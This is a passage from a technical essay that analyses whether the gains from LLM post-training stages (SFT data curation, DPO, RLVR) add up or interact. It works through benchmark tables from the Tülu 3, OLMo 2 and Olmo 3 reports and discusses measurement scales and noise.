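| As strong as the combined model | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | +8.1 |

The gains appear to overlap against the weaker opponent and to strengthen each other against the stronger one. On the log-odds scale, the interaction is zero in both cases, but only because the example assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength. Real judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and single strengths can't explain those results.

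The Tülu 3 win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for response length, show a reversal of this kind. DPO raised the 8B model's win rate from 12.4 to 33.5 percent and the 70B model's from 26.3 to 49.6 percent. The larger model gained 2.2 percentage points more, but it gained less in log-odds, 1.01 compared with 1.27.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment with two rounds of DPO, the same calculation reduces the contrast for Zephyr-7B with the ready-made responses first from +6.9 points to only +0.06 in log-odds. The two rounds roughly added on that scale, and much of the apparent synergy comes from starting near the floor. Changing the scale cannot reverse the order effect, because the better of the two sequences stays ahead on any monotone scale.

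### Averages in which interactions cancel

DPO raised the average of Tülu 3's twelve benchmarks by 4.1 points at 8B and 3.6 at 70B. The contrast of −0.5 suggests that DPO helped both models about equally, but it combines seven positive contrasts with five negative ones. These are the five largest:

| Benchmark | DPO gain at 8B | DPO gain at 70B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | +8.3 | +0.5 | −7.8 |
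| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +8.1 | +2.4 | −5.7 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | +1.2 | −3.1 | −4.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −2.8 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.2 |

The last three rows are crossovers, which, if real, would survive any rescaling. But the changes on HumanEval+ amount to fewer than five of its 164 problems, so neither direction is certain. The average also mixes units. AlpacaEval's win rate accounted for 43 percent of the 8B model's average gain and 54 percent of the 70B model's, so a different opponent could have changed the overall contrast.

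Averaging over questions creates a further problem, because a model's average score on one measure does not determine its average on another. When Malladi and colleagues filtered their SFT data, the proportion of MBPP+ programming problems that the model solved in a single attempt fell from 53.0 to 51.4 percent, while the proportion it solved at least once in sixteen attempts rose from 74.7 to 78.8 percent. On any one problem, a higher chance of success per attempt means a higher chance over sixteen, but the averages across problems can move in opposite directions. If the chance per attempt falls from 90 to 80 percent on an easy problem and rises from 2 to 8 percent on a hard one, the single-attempt average falls from 46 to 44 percent while the sixteen-attempt average rises from 64 to 87 percent. Loftus's guarantee for crossovers covers rescalings of the average score but not a switch to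 another measure.

### How many benchmarks are near their ceiling

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score observed. They call clustering at a low score stagnation, since better models may still score higher. Their saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by its standard error.

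The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. This makes the standard error six times as large for a benchmark the size of GSM8K. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation category. The index also describes saturation for the leading models, so an 8-billion-parameter research model may still have plenty of room to improve on a benchmark that no longer separates them.

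Choosing a recent benchmark does not guarantee avoiding a ceiling. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that the saturation rate in that study was 54.5 percent for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent for those less than two years old. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Harder questions, item-level models and a second scale

Harder questions can reveal gains that an easy benchmark hides. DPO barely changed the 70B model's score on HumanEval (92.9 to 92.4) but raised its score on the harder BigCodeBench from 12.2 to 23.0. The 8B model fell from 11.5 to 9.5 on BigCodeBench, where its low starting score left little room to show a loss. Changing the benchmark may also change what is being measured. DPO added 10.5 points to the 8B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and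 colleagues attribute the weaker transfer mainly to formatting, because their models tended to write answers in the LaTeX style that MATH requires, which the marking program for DeepMind Mathematics sometimes failed to read.

An item-level logistic model uses the answers to individual questions instead of the average:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mq}}{1-p_{mq}} = \alpha + \beta_F F_m + \beta_P P_m + \beta_{FP}F_mP_m - d_q$$

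Here $p_{mq}$ is the probability that model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly, $F_m$ and $P_m$ are the earlier 0/1 variables for the filter and preference training, $d_q$ is the question's difficulty, and $\beta_{FP}$ is the interaction. Including each question's difficulty corrects a distortion in log-odds calculated from the average score. Suppose half the questions have difficulty −2 and half +2, $\alpha$ is 0, and each component adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The average scores are then 50.0 percent with neither component, 61.1 percent with either one alone, and 74.1 percent with both. The log-odds of these averages have an interaction contrast of +0.15, although $\beta_{FP}$ is zero.

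The statistical model assumes that a component helps equally, in log-odds, on every question. This assumption fails if, for example, a filter improves history answers but not algebra answers. Wrong answer keys still distort the estimates, and questions that all four language models get right provide almost no information about which is better. More attempts per question help only if the language models sometimes fail. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applies a related family of statistical models to language-model evaluation, measures saturation by how consistently the score rises from one training checkpoint to the next. A steady rise shows that the test still registers improvement, but not that equal rises represent equal improvements.

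Developers can report the contrast in both points and log-odds using the same scores. If the signs agree, as they do for GSM8K, the conclusion depends less on the choice of scale, but it could still be wrong because an unnoticed ceiling below 100 percent can distort the results on both scales in the same direction. If the signs disagree, as they do for AlpacaEval, anyone who claims synergy has to say which scale they used. Developers should also choose the main scale before they see the scores, so that they can't pick whichever gives the more attractive result.

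Wagenmakers and colleagues describe another approach, called matching, in which researchers adjust the study time so that different groups start with the same recall. A developer could similarly train the SFT model on uncurated data for longer, until it scores the same as the curated model, and then apply DPO to both. If both score 54 before DPO, and 60 and 62 after it, the gains differ on every monotone scale. The developer would need enough runs to rule out a small difference in the starting scores. The two SFT models would also have trained for different lengths of time, so the developer could not attribute the difference in DPO's gain to curation alone.

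## What the Tülu 3 experiments show about additivity

Lambert and colleagues published dozens of comparisons from the development of Tülu 3, and most of them vary one thing at a time. Sorting them into the cells of a two-by-two design shows which interactions a reader can calculate:

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed fixed | What an interaction would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT ablations, 8B | SFT data | No preference training | The same models after DPO |
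| Algorithms | DPO, two variants of it, and PPO | UltraFeedback pairs, an early SFT checkpoint | The same algorithms on other pairs |
| Preference mixes, 8B | Preference data | A length-normalised form of DPO | The same mixes under another algorithm |
| Learning rates, 70B | Preference mix and learning rate | An older SFT checkpoint | Nothing |
| Best mix or UltraFeedback | Preference mix and model size | Preference training with DPO | Nothing, though the best mix differs by size |
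| Starting points for RLVR | DPO and RLVR, each absent or present | SFT data | Nothing |

None of the three complete designs crosses curated SFT data with the presence of preference training.

### SFT data tested without preference training

For the SFT ablations, Lambert and colleagues removed one group of examples at a time from the 8B model's training mix and repeated SFT:

| SFT data | Average of twelve benchmarks | Loss |
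|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | |
| Without WildChat (conversations between real users and a chatbot) | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Without persona data (prompts that a model wrote in the role of invented people) | 58.6 | 1.5 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 2.1 |

These losses are unlikely to be due to chance, since the full mix's score barely changed with the seed. But 60.1 is the best of the full mix's five runs, so the losses are probably overstated by about 0.2 points.

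The table does not show whether the groups' contributions add up. If they did, a model trained without either WildChat or the safety data would score 56.8, but the table includes no such model. Some persona prompts are also mathematics problems, so removing the persona data and removing the mathematics data may take out some of the same examples.

Lambert and colleagues call the safety data "orthogonal" to the other skills, meaning that removing it left most other benchmark scores about the same. The averages support this. Removing the data lowered the average of twelve benchmarks by 2.1 points, or about 25 points in total. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, which accounts for 18.4 of those points. The remaining 7 or so, spread over the other eleven benchmarks, average about 0.6 points each.

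So the safety data had little effect on other skills. The ablation can't show whether the data's effect on the safety score adds to DPO's, because training stopped after SFT for all five models.

### The missing safety model

With the safety data included, the model's safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The ablation table has no model that went through SFT without the safety data and then through DPO. If $x$ is the score that model would have had, the safety data are worth $87.2 - x$ points after DPO. They were worth 18.4 before it, so the interaction contrast is

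$$I = (87.2 - x) - 18.4 = 68.8 - x$$

Very different values of $x$ are compatible with the published scores:

| Score without safety data, after DPO ($x$) | Change that DPO makes to this model | Value of the safety data after DPO | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | −14.7 | 27.2 | +8.8 |
| 68.8 | −5.9 | 18.4 | 0 |
| 74.7 | 0 | 12.5 | −5.9 |
| 87.2 | +12.5 | 0 | −18.4 |

The interaction could have either sign, given how Lambert and colleagues built their preference pairs. GPT-4o did not rate the responses for harmlessness, so a response that complied with a dangerous request could win its pair. This may be why DPO lowered the safety score, and a model trained without safety examples might lose even more. But the preference mix also reuses many SFT prompts. If these include safety prompts where the chosen response was a refusal, DPO could have taught some of what the SFT data left out, and the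 two gains would overlap.

Whether the effects add also depends on the scale. In log-odds, they would add if $x$ were about 59.9, rather than 68.8 as in points. Any $x$ between those two values would look like synergy in points and overlap in log-odds.

A developer training the missing model would first have to decide whether "without safety data" applies to SFT alone or also to the preference mix. Removing the safety examples only from SFT would show how much DPO can make up for their absence. Removing the same prompts from the preference mix as well would show the total gain from collecting safety prompts.

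The gap also affects how much we can conclude from the other SFT ablations. Lambert and colleagues built the SFT mix by finding the best data for each skill, combining them, and then adding or removing datasets to improve the skills that lagged. This method works if the better SFT model is still better after DPO. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides about taking academic methods into large open models, describe one SFT model that scored below another before DPO but far above it afterwards. This would be a crossover interaction, though the slide gives no scores and does not identify the models. Lambert led the work on Tülu 3, so the slide is good testimony that developers run into such reversals, but it does not show how often they happen or whether one happened in Tülu 3.

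### Algorithms compared on one dataset

Lambert and colleagues chose their preference-training algorithm early, using the UltraFeedback pairs and an early SFT checkpoint. They settled on length-normalised DPO. It divides each $h(y)$ in the DPO loss by $|y|$, the number of tokens in the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right]$$

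Suppose training makes every token of two responses 1 percent more likely. Then $h$ is 0.50 for a response of 50 tokens and 1.99 for one of 200. Dividing each value by the response's length gives 0.01 for both. This reduces the influence of length, which is useful because people and models that judge responses tend to favour long ones. The division also makes the values inside the brackets much smaller, so developers use a larger $\beta$, here from 2 to 15 instead of 0.1.

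These are the average benchmark scores from that comparison:

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT checkpoint) | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT checkpoint, but it had six runs, while the other methods had one or two each. Its scores span 10.5 points and average 54.1, which is below the score from the single run of ordinary DPO.

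Besides normalising for length, the winning run made one pass through the pairs, while the ordinary DPO run made three. When length-normalised DPO made three passes at the same learning rate as ordinary DPO, it scored between 46.8 and 55.7 depending on $\beta$, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO. With $\beta = 5$, cutting the passes from three to one raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. The advantage may therefore come from shorter training, which might have helped ordinary DPO too.

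Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO again, this time with prompts from one of their own preference mixes. They trained the reward model once and did not tune it. They concluded that the two gave roughly similar results with better tuning and length normalisation, and kept DPO because it was simpler and needed less compute.

Both comparisons fill one row of the design that crosses preference data with algorithm, and the experiments on preference data fill one column. As with Yates's two imaginary experimenters, the remaining cells are missing, and they could matter. Adding on-policy pairs might help DPO more than PPO, which already trains on the model's own responses. Or it might help PPO just as much, by making the reward model more accurate on the kind of text the model produces. To find out, a developer would need to run PPO on at least two preference mixes,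 one with on-policy pairs and one without.

Separate experiments allow a rough estimate of how gains from SFT data and DPO combine. On the early SFT checkpoint, the best run on UltraFeedback added 1.6 points. On the finished 8B SFT model, DPO with the best preference mix added 4.1 points. That mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at this size, so UltraFeedback alone might have added 2.3. The contrast would then be +0.7, meaning that DPO helped slightly more after the improved SFT stage.

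This estimate is too uncertain to support a claim of synergy. The 1.8 points may come from a different SFT checkpoint, and the early gain is the best of six settings. The two SFT models may also differ in more than their data. The finished SFT model averages 60.1 in the ablations but 60.6 in the stage-by-stage results, a difference more than half the size of the contrast. The estimate does suggest that a better SFT model still left DPO plenty to improve.

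### Preference datasets compared under one algorithm

With the algorithm fixed, Lambert and colleagues looked for the best combination of preference datasets for the 8B model. They began with 116,355 pairs built from prompts already used in SFT and then added other sources. Their published selection of these experiments contains fourteen mixes drawn from ten candidate datasets:

| Datasets in the mix | Average scores after DPO |
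|---|---|
| 1 | 60.54 |
| 2 | 60.84, 60.86, 60.87, 61.35 |
| 3 | 61.59 |
| 4 | 61.29, 61.76, 61.83 |
| 5 | 61.25, 62.27 |
| 6 | 61.17, 61.55, 61.99 |

Adding datasets helped up to a point. The best mix combined five datasets and beat the starting data by 1.73 points, but all three mixes of six datasets scored lower than the best mix. Ten datasets allow 1,023 mixes, so the search covered few of the possible interactions. Geng and Lambert still list prompt mixing among the unstudied details of preference data.

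One preference dataset, which uses persona-based prompts to teach precise instruction-following, may interact with the other preference data. When Lambert and colleagues added it to the starting data, the average rose from 60.5 to 60.8 and the score on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, rose from 72.1 to 79.1. When they added it to a nearly complete mix, IFEval again improved significantly but the average fell slightly. The dataset's effect on the average therefore appears to change sign depending on the other preference data. The evidence is weak, because the 0.3-point gain in the average is only about 1.6 standard errors if DPO runs vary as much as the 8B model's SFT runs did. Lambert and colleagues kept the dataset in the 8B mix for the sake of IFEval. The average gain on the starting data was no longer a reason to keep it.

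Another comparison bears on how SFT and DPO depend on each other. Lambert and colleagues built preference pairs from one set of prompts in three ways: with both responses from other models, with one response always from the 8B SFT model, and with a mixture of these. Including the SFT model's own responses gave better results. This fits the concern that measuring the interaction with fixed pairs will favour the SFT model that wrote the responses. The problem may be small in Tülu 3, since the dataset labelled as on-policy supplies only 19,444 of the 8B model's 271,409 pairs, or 7 percent.

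In the other comparison, DPO on 100,000 prompts from the SFT mix did slightly worse than DPO on unused prompts from the same sources. Overlap between the stages would produce this result, because the model has less left to learn from a prompt it has already seen. But with WildChat prompts, adding only those seen in SFT gave a better average than adding seen and unseen ones together. The unused prompts may also have differed in quality for reasons unrelated to SFT. A cleaner test would split the prompts randomly in half, train one SFT model on each half, and then run DPO on each model with each half separately. Every prompt would then be familiar to one model and new to the other, so the interaction contrast would isolate the effect of familiarity.

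The mixes differ in number of pairs as well as content, which complicates all these comparisons. Lambert and colleagues found that more unique prompts improved DPO, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing the same prompts with other responses did not help on average. Size is not all that matters, though, since *When Data is the Algorithm* later reported a mix of examples from five open preference datasets that beat the best of them with 30 percent fewer examples.

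### A crossover between preference mix and learning rate

The comparison of learning rates for the 70B model contains a complete two-by-two design, although Lambert and colleagues were only looking for a good setting. They used two preference mixes. Mix 1 combined UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 (another public preference dataset), persona-based instruction-following pairs and on-policy pairs. Mix 2 was their best mix for the 70B model. Both runs of DPO started from an older SFT checkpoint, with these average scores:

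| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Advantage of Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷** | 72.74 | 71.14 | −1.60 |
| **Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷** | 71.17 | 74.35 | +3.18 |

The interaction contrast is

$$I = (74.35 - 71.17) - (71.14 - 72.74) = 3.18 + 1.60 = 4.78$$

Mix 2 is better at the lower rate but worse at the higher one. When each mix uses its better rate, Mix 2 leads by 1.61 points, so a developer who tested only at the higher rate would have rejected the better finished recipe.

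Each cell has one reported run. The standard deviation across seeds for the 70B SFT model was 1.33 points. If DPO runs vary by the same amount, the contrast has a standard error of about 2.7 points and is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The crossover is even less certain, because the 1.60-point loss at the higher rate is smaller than its standard error of 1.9 points.

This yardstick is crude and may be too pessimistic. If all four DPO runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, variation from SFT cancels out of the contrast, leaving only variation from DPO. Lambert and colleagues also ran Mix 1 at two lower learning rates, and the scores at the three lowest rates were 71.17, 71.12 and 71.06. If the rate made no difference in that range and runs had a standard deviation of 1.33 points, three scores would be this close only about 0.2 percent of the time. The variation at those rates was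 therefore probably smaller. The contrast would be significant at the 5 percent level if DPO's own standard deviation were below about 1.2 points. But the close scores may understate that variation, because the runs may have shared a seed and training at a higher rate may be less stable. The result is suggestive, and repeating the four cells with a few seeds would settle whether it holds.

If the interaction is real, it may come from the number of pairs rather than their quality. The finished 70B mix contains 334,302 pairs, so one pass at the final batch size takes about 2,600 updates. Three of Mix 1's four datasets total about 81,000 pairs at the sizes used in the final mixes, so Mix 2 is probably several times larger than Mix 1. A larger dataset gives the model more updates, and a lower learning rate limits the total change. A developer could test this by cutting Mix 2 down to the size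 of Mix 1 and repeating both runs. If the smaller version does best at the higher rate, the number of pairs was responsible.

The same problem affects a comparison that looks more like evidence about data quality. The best preference mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B, so its advantage was 1.5 points larger at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because UltraFeedback's responses come mostly from models weaker than the 70B model. This is plausible, and it would mean that the value of better preference data depends on the model being trained.

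Yet the contrast of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.9 judging by the SFT seed variation at each size. The best mix also contains different data at the two sizes. Only the 8B mix has 19,890 persona-based pairs, and only the 70B mix has 82,783 pairs from unused WildChat prompts. The learning rate could also contribute. Mix 1, which included UltraFeedback, did better at the higher rate, so UltraFeedback alone may have been at a disadvantage if it ran at the 70B model's final rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Finally, Lambert and colleagues picked the best mixes for their high scores on the development benchmarks but did not select UltraFeedback that way. This inflates the mixes' advantage at both sizes, and probably more at 70B if runs at that size are noisier.

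### RLVR with and without DPO

The comparison of starting points for RLVR includes all four combinations: SFT alone, SFT with DPO, SFT with RLVR, and SFT with both. Lambert and colleagues report that RLVR raised scores by up to 1.7 points on MATH, 3.3 on GSM8K and 1.3 on IFEval when it started from the DPO model, and by more when it started from the SFT model.

The interaction contrast in points is therefore negative, which means the gains partly overlap. The overlap is easy to explain for instruction-following because the preference mixes contain pairs made for that skill, and RLVR then rewards the model for satisfying checkable instructions.

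Part of the overlap could instead come from measuring gains in percentage points, because DPO also moves the model closer to the ceiling. On GSM8K, RLVR raised the 8B DPO model from 84.3 to 87.6, a gain of 3.3 points. The same gain in log-odds would raise the SFT model by 4.6 points, from 76.2 to 80.8. If RLVR added more than 4.6 points to the SFT model, its gain overlaps with DPO's on both scales. If it added between 3.3 and 4.6 points, the gains overlap in points but strengthen each other in log-odds.

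## What the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 experiments show about additivity

Ai2 next applied the Tülu 3 recipe to base models it had pretrained. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR but changed the data. For SFT, they tried removing the multilingual examples, since the base models had not been trained for multilingual tasks. This lowered the average score by about half a point, so they concluded that the Tülu 3 mix would be hard to improve by removing data that seemed irrelevant. For DPO, they used responses only from models with permissive licences and built separate preference datasets for the 7B and 13B models, each with some on-policy responses.

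The OLMo 2 team cleaned the SFT data further for the 1B and 32B models. They removed examples that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date and kept synthetic math problems only when a majority of five generated answers agreed. They also applied these filters to the chosen responses in the 32B model's preference pairs.

These are the averages over ten benchmarks after each stage:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Gain from DPO | Gain from DPO without AlpacaEval 2 |
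|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 7.1 | 4.8 |

Each model went through only one sequence of training stages, so the table does not show what DPO would add after different SFT data, or what RLVR would add without DPO. In the last column, the two models with cleaner SFT data gained more from DPO than the other two. But the models also differ in size, and the 32B model had cleaner preference pairs as well, so this isn't evidence that SFT curation makes DPO more effective.

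After RLVR, the 32B model's scores rose by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on MATH and 1.8 on IFEval, but its safety score fell by 6.0, and its average stayed at 68.8.

### Seeds, learning rates and a repeated RLVR stage

For the 7B and 13B models, Walsh and colleagues used one seed while searching for good settings and up to four with the settings they chose. They then applied RLVR to the best DPO checkpoints. If those checkpoints scored well partly by chance and lose some of that advantage during RLVR, the stage-by-stage table overstates the gain from DPO and understates the gain from RLVR.

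Three 7B SFT runs with identical settings scored 49.97, 49.74 and 49.59, a standard deviation of 0.19. Given that spread, the half-point loss from removing multilingual data is just under two standard errors if it compares two single runs.

OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama-based Tülu 3 models. The 32B model did best in DPO at 2 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the final rate for the 70B Tülu 3 model. A developer who reused the Tülu 3 rate on OLMo 2 would probably have undertrained every cell that used DPO.

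The 13B model went through RLVR three times. The first run used GSM8K, MATH and instruction-following prompts together, but left the model's mathematics scores below those of an earlier development model. So Walsh and colleagues trained it again on GSM8K alone, and then on MATH alone. RLVR added 5.1 points on GSM8K at 13B and 2.5 at 7B, where they ran it once. The larger gain may therefore come from the two extra runs rather than from the model's size. The 1B and 32B models used GRPO instead of PPO, so the RLVR column combines results from different treatments.

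### Delta learning

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues changed how they built preference pairs. They followed delta learning, the principle that the gap in quality between a pair's two responses matters much more than how good either one is, which came from earlier work led by Scott Geng.

This might work because the DPO loss compares the two responses instead of rewarding one outright. If both responses open with the same needless restatement of the question, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other gives little net push toward restating questions. Training then mostly teaches the difference between them, such as a correct reasoning step. SFT on the chosen response would teach both the restatement and the correct step.

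Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of the 7B reasoning model. They either continued SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, or used DPO to favour those responses over ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Starting model | Further SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
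| GPQA (advanced science) | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
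| IFEval (instructions) | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores, and the average fell by 5.8 points, while DPO raised seven scores, and the average rose by 2.6. A developer who tested the Qwen3 32B responses only with SFT would have discarded them, although they were useful as the preferred responses in DPO pairs.

The cause of the SFT loss is less certain. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the new responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. But almost any further SFT might have hurt a model that had just finished a long SFT stage. Continuing SFT on the original data for the same number of steps would distinguish between these explanations.

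The experiment tests one dataset under two methods, which is half of a two-by-two design. Completing it would require a second set of responses, used once for SFT and once as the chosen half of DPO pairs. The 8.4-point gap between the two trained models is the difference between the methods on this dataset, and it also reflects the rejected responses, which only DPO used. The gap is good evidence that a dataset's value depends on the training method, but it doesn't show whether switching to a better dataset would help DPO more than it would help SFT.

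Ettinger and colleagues also found signs of this principle when they had GPT-4.1 judge pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. When stronger models wrote the responses, the average after DPO was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the older OLMo 2 pairs. Making sure that weak models also contributed responses raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Curation for DPO can therefore mean deliberately adding poor responses, which would make little sense for SFT.

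### DPO and RLVR, alone and together

The Olmo 3 report also contains a complete two-by-two design. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B reasoning model, starting from either the SFT model or the DPO model. The interaction contrast in the table is RLVR's gain after DPO minus its gain without DPO. The last column gives the contrast's standard error from evaluation noise alone, estimated from the variation they found when they evaluated 14 models three times each. This estimate assumes that each score comes from a single evaluation.

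| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | All three | Interaction contrast | Evaluation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +4.7 | 3.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | −2.9 | 1.1 |
| AGIEval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | −3.3 | not given |
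| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | −4.6 | 0.6 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | +1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | −0.3 | about 0.4 |

The gains from DPO and RLVR look additive on average, but not on every benchmark. RLVR added an average of 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 after it, a difference that evaluation noise could easily produce. That average difference combines four positive contrasts with six negative ones, and several are too large to be evaluation noise. BigBenchHard and LiveCodeBench both show crossovers, in which the sign of RLVR's effect depends on whether DPO came first. On BigBenchHard, RLVR lowered the SFT model's score by 0.9 points and raised the DPO model's by 3.1. On LiveCodeBench, it added 2.9 points without DPO and subtracted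 1.7 after it.

Each combination of stages has only one training run, so seed variance could explain some of these patterns. The GPQA contrast is especially doubtful. The finished 7B model, which also went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, averaged 46.2 on GPQA over three evaluations. Using that score instead of 50.2 would reduce the contrast from +4.7 to +0.7.

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO is a better starting point for RLVR than SFT, and the final averages support this conclusion. They describe three patterns during training. The DPO model often stays ahead on AlpacaEval, which RLVR doesn't improve. Both models end with similar scores on OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that RLVR targets directly. The SFT model nearly catches up on AIME 2025, where the DPO model is hard to improve further.

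Ettinger and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning yields "greater improvements" after DPO than directly after SFT. Final scores were higher with DPO, but the average gain from reinforcement learning was slightly larger without it. Some benchmarks, such as BigBenchHard, therefore support the claim that preference training "primes" the model for reinforcement learning, but the average does not. The paper does give a reason to expect such an effect. The DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had more correct solutions to reinforce.

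If RLVR brings both starting models to the same final score, the interaction contrast is exactly minus DPO's earlier gain, so its sign depends only on whether DPO had raised or lowered the score. DPO had raised ZebraLogic by 2.7 points, and the contrast there is −2.9. It had lowered IFEval by 2.0 points, and the contrast there is +1.5. The positive IFEval contrast is more simply explained by RLVR repairing the damage from DPO and bringing both models to about the same level than by DPO preparing the model to follow instructions.

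For each starting model, Ettinger and colleagues removed the RLVR prompts it already solved easily, so the two runs also used different prompts. This makes the result a regenerated contrast, but the choice of prompts seems to matter little here, because the SFT model performed about the same when they trained it on the prompts filtered for the DPO model.

This experiment crosses two training methods, DPO and RLVR, each with its own data. It shows how they combine in one recipe, but not whether better preference pairs or better SFT data would add to the gain from either method.

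### Preference data crossed with RLVR and with other preference data

A qualitative result from Olmo 3 Instruct comes closer to crossing data curation with a training method. Larger models tend to write longer responses, so DPO can teach a model to ramble. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The model trained on filtered pairs did worse before RLVR on benchmarks that reward long answers, such as AIME and MATH, but was better overall after RLVR.

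If this result holds across seeds, it is a crossover between curation and RLVR, and a developer who chose preference data by the scores right after DPO would have rejected the filter. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the crossover arose because RLVR cut off responses at 8,000 tokens, which leaves a concise model more room to reason. Repeating RLVR from both DPO models with a longer limit would test this explanation. If the filter's advantage disappeared, it would have depended on RLVR's response limit.

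Another comparison crosses two kinds of preference pairs. One kind matches responses from a large and a small Qwen3 model, and GPT-4.1 judges the other. The averages after DPO were:

| | No GPT-judged pairs | GPT-judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **No large–small pairs** | 51.9 (SFT only) | 57.4 |
| **Large–small pairs** | 57.6 | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues call the gains "complementary", and using both kinds of pair was indeed better than using either one, but the gains were not additive. The separate gains were 5.5 and 5.7 points, which sum to 11.2, while the combined gain was 8.5, a contrast of −2.7. AlpacaEval accounts for 2.2 points of the shortfall, because either kind of pair nearly doubled the win rate on its own and adding the other kind raised it little further. On BigBenchHard, the contrast was +11.5, because the combined data raised the score to 66.9, when neither kind alone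 had raised it above 53.6.

Both factors in this table concern data, and all three trained models used DPO. The benefit of adding one dataset evidently depends on the others in the mix, as the Tülu 3 searches had suggested.

### The number of pairs as a tuning setting

More preference data did not always help Olmo 3. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until the model had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell, while the AIME 2024 score was still rising at that point. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tune the dataset size along with the learning rate. They make only one pass through the pairs, so a smaller dataset also ends training sooner.

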